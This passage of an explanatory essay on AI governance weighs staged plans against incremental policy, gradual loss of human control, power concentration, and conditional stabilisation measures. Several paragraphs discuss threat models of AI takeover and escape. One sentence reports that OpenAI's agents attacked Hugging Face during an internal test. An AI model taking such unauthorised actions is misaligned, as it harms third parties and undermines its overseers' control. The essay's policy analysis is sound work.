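Safety measures can also damage the goals that come later. Humanity could lose its ability to steer its future suddenly, if a company, a government or an AI system seized control, or gradually, through competition. Suppose a bank keeps people in charge of its lending and loses customers to a rival whose AI decides in seconds. The bank then hands its lending decisions to AI too, and hospitals, armies and ministries do the same with their own decisions. Each decision to hand over control makes sense on its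 own, but together they leave nobody able to change direction.

Central control of AI would restrain this competition, but it would also create a position of power worth seizing. Spreading AI widely would make power harder to seize but would intensify the competition. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar conflict in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and they doubt that compromise will resolve it.

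| Measure | What it protects against | What it may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing only a few licensed developers | Uncontrolled superintelligence | Concentration of power, and dependence on a few models with the same flaws |
| Releasing powerful models openly | Domination by a few companies | Loss of control, if superintelligence is possible |
| Requiring developers to be transparent | Both kinds of danger | Little, apart from costs to industry |

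If most of the economy used two or three approved AI models, a single flaw could affect nearly all of it. Something similar happened in the 2000s, when malicious programs called worms spread rapidly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

In a more hopeful reply, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI could create so much wealth that nearly every party would do better by cooperating than by fighting for a larger share. He calls such outcomes "Paretotopian", after Pareto improvements, changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off.

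To see why growth matters, suppose two countries each own half the world's wealth and value every doubling of their own wealth equally. If they cooperate, both become 100 times richer, which is about 6.6 doublings. If they fight, the winner gets the entire larger economy, which is about 7.6 doublings, and the loser keeps only its current wealth. A country should fight only if its chance of winning is above 87%. If cooperation only doubled each country's wealth, the threshold would be 50%.

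The argument is weaker for anyone who values resources in direct proportion to their amount, for example because they want to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy lives. For them, the threshold would be about 33% if cooperation doubled each country's wealth, and growth could never raise it above 50%. Even if two governments would both prefer to share, one may also attack out of fear that the other will attack first.

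Institutions could raise the chance of Drexler's outcome by making agreements easier to reach. Countries often miss mutually beneficial deals because they can't establish the facts, settle what they want, negotiate terms or check that the other side complies. AI advisers and secure monitoring equipment could help with all of these problems. Partners could use the gains for defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and for health and education, which would attract more partners. Safety, stability and flourishing would then improve together in small steps.

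Bostrom and colleagues warn that an AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would make people's consent meaningless, which is a danger for any plan based on agreement. They suggest that consent might count only if a person had access to a qualified AI adviser. Any exit condition that relies on public support, such as the one in the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, would need the same protection.

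This gradual approach fails if one actor suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. The monitoring equipment and defences also take years to build, so the approach may need a slowdown first, which brings back part of the staged order. The objection to staging is strong against a strict sequence that gives people nothing until safety is complete. Plan A largely avoids this objection by delivering medicine and dividends before anyone has solved alignment, though it may leave citizens with less political influence.

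### Long plans may fail under deep uncertainty

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the classic case against comprehensive planning in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that nobody can handle a complicated problem the way textbook theory recommends, by first agreeing on goals, then examining every option and choosing the best. Officials don't know enough, and people often can't rank their values until they face a specific choice. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one and correct it.

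Making policy in small steps doesn't require people to share a final goal. Liberals and conservatives could both support an extension of old-age insurance for different reasons. Small steps also make mistakes easier to notice and reverse. A staged plan, by contrast, requires governments to agree on the order of several large goals and keep to it for decades. But Lindblom acknowledged that small steps can lead officials to neglect important values or overlook an excellent policy because it differs too much from the present one.

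Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar approach to AI. They expect it to be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, but to spread through the economy only as fast as organisations can change. They reject policies based on estimates of the chance of catastrophe, because there are no similar past events or precise models to calculate it from. In their view, governments should prefer policies that people with very different beliefs can accept and that do little harm if the assumptions behind them prove false.

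They therefore recommend resilience, the ability to withstand shocks and recover from them, over restrictions on who may build powerful AI. Most of their proposals would be useful however AI develops. These include support for a free press, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Others, such as encouraging open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue this second group cautiously for now and prepare to change course.

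In their May 2026 update, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to Derek Thompson's essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson, a journalist, accepted their forecast of slow effects on jobs but found the security risks alarming enough to justify extraordinary government action. They reply that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain only a little time. They would use that time to test the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that governments have neglected this work, which is much more complicated than restricting a few companies because it needs money from legislators and cooperation between many agencies.

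Their own proposal has the same weakness. If the American government is too slow and divided to build resilience, recommending that it do so may achieve no more than recommending that it sign a treaty. However, each hospital or power company that improves its defences benefits without waiting for the others.

A more basic reply is Miotti's point that correction works only if someone survives to make it. Suppose society takes 50 small steps with AI, each with a 9% chance of a mistake it can fix and a 1% chance of one it can't. It would expect to fix four or five mistakes, but it would also have about a 40% chance of making at least one it couldn't fix. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response, names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has spread around the world, whereas a hospital can restore its files after a cyberattack.

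Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations will test AI in less important tasks before trusting it with dangerous ones, and will stop using systems that fail. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. But a 2% chance would have been a good reason to prepare to deflect the asteroid while measurements continued.

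Events in 2026 gave each side some support. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so the danger arose before any customer had decided whether to trust them. Yet the damage was limited, and OpenAI found the weaknesses and improved its monitoring, much as Lindblom would have hoped. But this evidence comes from systems that people could still stop. In July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI begins to improve itself. This qualification is significant because the possibility of such a discontinuity is one of the main reasons ControlAI and MIRI want to stop early.

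Restrictions can also cause irreversible mistakes. If a government uses AI controls to make itself permanent, people can't undo that any more than they can undo deaths from a pandemic. The important distinction is therefore between decisions people can reverse and those they can't. Small steps suit most uses of AI in offices and schools, but not the release of a system that might escape or the creation of a global authority that nobody could dissolve.

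### Directions of change instead of an end state

Bostrom and colleagues propose a way to plan without agreeing on a final goal. They call it a vector field approach. In mathematics, a vector field is like a map with an arrow at every point. Here, a person's present political position is a point on the map, and the arrow shows how that position should change if superintelligence is coming.

For example, someone who now gives economic equality a weight of *X* might give it *X* + *c* under the new conditions. A person who starts at 2 on a ten-point scale and one who starts at 7 might each move up one point. They would still disagree about equality but could support some of the same changes. The table lists some of the directions that Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

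| Direction | Reason |
|---|---|
| Put more effort into safety and caution | The risk of destruction is unusually high |
| Deliver the benefits of safe AI in good time | People alive now could gain much longer and better lives |
| Give everyone a share of the benefits | Everyone bears the risk, including people who never agreed to it |
| Preserve some continuity in wealth and power | Rapid change could concentrate both |
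| Prevent the mistreatment of digital minds | Developers could create vast numbers of them cheaply |
| Make governments able to act faster | Events could overtake normal treaties |
| Prepare drastic measures to stabilise the world, for use if necessary | Countries may fail to cooperate in time |

Most of these directions are compatible with Lindblom's small steps. This year, a government can increase safety funding or promise to share benefits without deciding whether humanity needs a long reflection. People can also judge whether a policy moves in the right direction more easily than whether it leads to the best possible future.

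The approach leaves open how far to go in each direction and what to do when two of them conflict. Safety may require delay, while people who are old or ill need the benefits of AI soon. A government able to change its constitution quickly could respond to a dangerous AI, but citizens have good reason to fear that ability, given the history of emergency powers. Its proponents accept that others still have to turn the directions into concrete policies.

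The last direction in the table, conditional stabilisation, comes closest to a compromise between incremental policy and a staged plan. Governments would take drastic action only if catastrophe would otherwise follow. This could include intensive global surveillance or a single authority able to overrule every country. The approach avoids decades of restrictions that may prove unnecessary, but someone has to recognise the danger in time, and the means to act must already exist. MIRI's proposed off switch is one version of this approach. A law creating the switch could require independent evidence before it is used, let a court review the decision, and state from the start the conditions for resuming development.
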